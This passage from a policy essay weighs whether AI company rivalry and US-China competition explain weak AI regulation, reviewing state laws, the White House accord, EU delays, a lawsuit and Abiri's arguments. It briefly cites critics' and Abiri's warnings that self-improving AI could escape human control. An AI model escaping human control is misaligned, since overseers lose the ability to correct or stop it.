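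Such an agreement faces obstacles besides mistrust. Antitrust enforcers might not let competitors coordinate their pace, and Chinese companies would not be party to it. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) add the pressure to make profits and opposition from President Trump. The companies moved fastest on the easiest part of Amodei's plan, with Altman immediately promising to give independent evaluators the same access as employees.

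On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement concluding that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accused the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* names two Nobel laureates, Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, among the signatories, and notes that both supporters and opponents of faster AI development backed the campaign. The critics cited the February change to the pause policy and the company's filing for investors. The filing described a "virtuous cycle", in which each version of its model Claude helps to build the next, as a potential competitive advantage.

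The organisers also accused Anthropic of trying to weaken proposed laws in California and New York. How companies respond to such laws helps show whether rivalry explains their behaviour, because a company that wants to be careful but fears its competitors should welcome a rule that binds them all. The September statements are consistent with this, and Anthropic publicly endorsed California's law before it passed. But in 2025, as Abiri documents, Google asked the federal government to override state laws on advanced models, and OpenAI complained that such laws could undermine national security. Those laws would have bound their American rivals equally. The companies can answer that the laws would not have bound Chinese developers, but profit probably explains part of what they attribute to competition.

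### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for such reports. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in November 2026 that the act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and that fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The maximum first fine is therefore less than 0.2% of any covered company's annual revenue. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect in January 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

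None of these three laws limits how powerful a model may be. GovAI observes that the laws in California and New York built on voluntary frameworks like Anthropic's. The states have largely made compulsory what the leading companies were already doing, which helps explain why the laws passed.

Legislators in California and New York tried to go further and keep dangerous models off the market, but both prohibitions failed. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a rule aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in the original RAISE Act in 2025, but lawmakers removed it in a deal with Governor Kathy Hochul.

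The federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee the whole process, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). In December, Reuters reported that the companies had until the end of the month to set up the teams and hire the auditors.

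The European Union's AI Act was the most ambitious law, but in July 2026 the EU postponed the act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Some of these duties will now apply from December 2027, 16 months late, and the rest from August 2028, a year late. The European Commission had argued that technical standards were not ready and that simpler rules would make Europe more competitive. The same amendment banned apps that use AI to undress people in photographs, with effect from 2 December 2026. European governments thus delayed rules that businesses considered costly and banned a product that gives a country no advantage over its rivals.

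Only a lawsuit aims to halt development itself. Claims Journal reported that Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. They want the court to use California's law on unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models, and they cite the companies' own warnings about the danger.

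| Measure | Legal force | What it requires | Would it stop development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Published safety frameworks and faster incident reports | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From January 2027 | Similar disclosure, with audits from 2028 | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls, auditors and board oversight | No |
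| EU high-risk duties | From December 2027 and August 2028 | Safety requirements for particular uses | No, but they can keep a product off the market |
| EU ban on undressing apps | In force | An end to one kind of product | Only for that product |
| Public Citizen lawsuit | Undecided | A court order against the most advanced models | Yes, if the plaintiffs win |

This record fits the claim about rivalry fairly well, since almost no binding rule on advanced AI restricts its development. But lawmakers are not always persuaded by the argument from competition. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters warned that America would lose the AI race to China without the ban, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

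### The argument about China

American politicians usually defend light regulation by pointing to China. Abiri quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who wanted to "outrace them in innovation" rather than burden developers with European-style rules. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Trump said at the signing, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," and added that there would probably be no second place. His tone later softened a little, and in early November 2026 he told reporters he did not mind guardrails if they did not leave the country far behind China. But Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that, although AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

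Rivalry can also lead a government to restrict AI. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*. The administration was evidently willing to interfere with an American company's business to keep its technology from other countries.

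China does regulate AI. Rules in force since August 2023 require companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering many generative AI services to the public. Baidu, a large Chinese technology company, had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while regulators assessed it. The rules mainly restrict what chatbots may say rather than how powerful they may become, and the government dropped a blanket licensing requirement from the draft. Abiri thinks it did so partly to help Chinese companies compete. Xi Jinping, China's leader, warned of AI's "unprecedented risks" in 2025 while urging officials to master its core technologies.

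American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both countries had also signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, whose only firm commitment, Abiri writes, was to meet again. Neither agreement limits the development of AI.

Whether the United States could slow down without China overtaking it depends on how close China is. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If training keeps getting more efficient at the rate Carlsmith cites, a developer with 7% of the leader's computing power would need just over two and a half years to match what the leader can do today. This comparison is rough,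 because it covers two sites rather than two countries, and a developer can use several sites at once.

China's best models are much closer than that, perhaps months behind. This is probably partly because Chinese developers can study American models and published research, and train their own models on the answers of American ones. If so, an American slowdown would slow Chinese companies too, since advancing the frontier is harder than catching up with it. But it would not stop them, because China has its own researchers and a growing supply of chips.

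### Abiri's three replies

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts for the sake of argument that national security is what matters and asks whether abandoning regulation would help. He calls this policy the Regulation Sacrifice and argues that it depends on three false assumptions.

The first is that a country can gain a lasting lead by moving faster for a short time. Abiri replies that leads in AI disappear within months. On a website where people compare chatbots' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. The MMLU result is weaker evidence than it seems, because by then the best models were scoring close to the maximum, which left little room for a gap.

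Abiri next disputes the assumption that safety rules slow companies down much. Britain's financial regulator let firms test new products under supervision, and the firms that took part raised 15% more money. The American drug regulator cut its median review time from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress modernised the process. Abiri also cites an analysis of 58 studies of environmental regulation, which found that the rules encouraged innovation. He concedes that bad rules slow firms. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and small banks suffered most.

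These examples show that a good regulator is better for business than a bad one, but not that regulated firms move faster than unregulated ones. A drug company would still get to market sooner if it needed no approval. Abiri's evidence from China is also mixed. He uses Baidu's six-month delay to show that China does regulate AI developers, then notes that most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks. But Baidu's delay also shows that safety rules can slow a company down.

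Finally, he replies that winning the race without safeguards would not make a country safer. Rivals would soon have the same capabilities, which could include help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the winner might build a system it could not control. Each country's effort to get ahead would make all of them less safe, a situation he calls mutually assured deregulation.

The best answer to Abiri is that a lead of a few months may be enough. In early 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before others had similar tools. Within weeks, the model had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. If AI systems begin to build better AI systems, a short lead could grow, and evidence from 2024 would be a poor guide to what happens next. But the Mythos case does not favour deregulation, because Anthropic used its lead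 by restricting access to the model.

Abiri's second reply also creates a problem for anyone who wants to stop AI. If a safety rule barely slows developers, rivalry gives a government little reason to reject it, but the rule will not delay superintelligence either. A rule intended to halt development has to slow companies down, so the studies of well-designed regulation give no reason to think its burden would be small.

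### Can a rule be both futile and ruinous?

Opponents of AI regulation often say that it cannot stop the technology. They also say that it would destroy the industry. In Paris in 2025, for example, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". These claims seem to contradict each other, because a rule strong enough to kill the industry should also be able to stop the technology.

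A rule can stop work in one country without stopping it in the rest of the world. American controls on encryption in the 1990s had some of this effect, costing American companies sales while foreign companies sold strong encryption anyway. With AI the effect could be much larger. Suppose American companies would build superintelligence in two years, and Chinese companies are six months behind and moving at the same speed. An American ban would end the American effort and delay superintelligence by only six months.

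The result changes if Chinese companies depend on American ones for ideas. If they moved half as fast without an American leader to follow, they would need five years to finish, and the ban would delay superintelligence by three years. The ban would still ruin the American industry, but it would no longer be nearly futile. People who make both claims therefore need to show that China would keep up its pace alone. Its recent success at catching up is weak evidence that it would.

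Opponents of AI regulation cannot claim that every kind of rule would both fail to stop the technology and destroy the industry. SB 53 will not stop superintelligence, but requiring companies to publish a safety framework will not destroy an industry whose leading companies had already published one. A treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose would do enormous damage to AI companies if every capable country enforced it, but it would do that damage by stopping their most advanced work. Someone who thinks such a treaty would be futile has to argue that governments would not sign it or that some of them would cheat, and the damage to the industry is not evidence of either.
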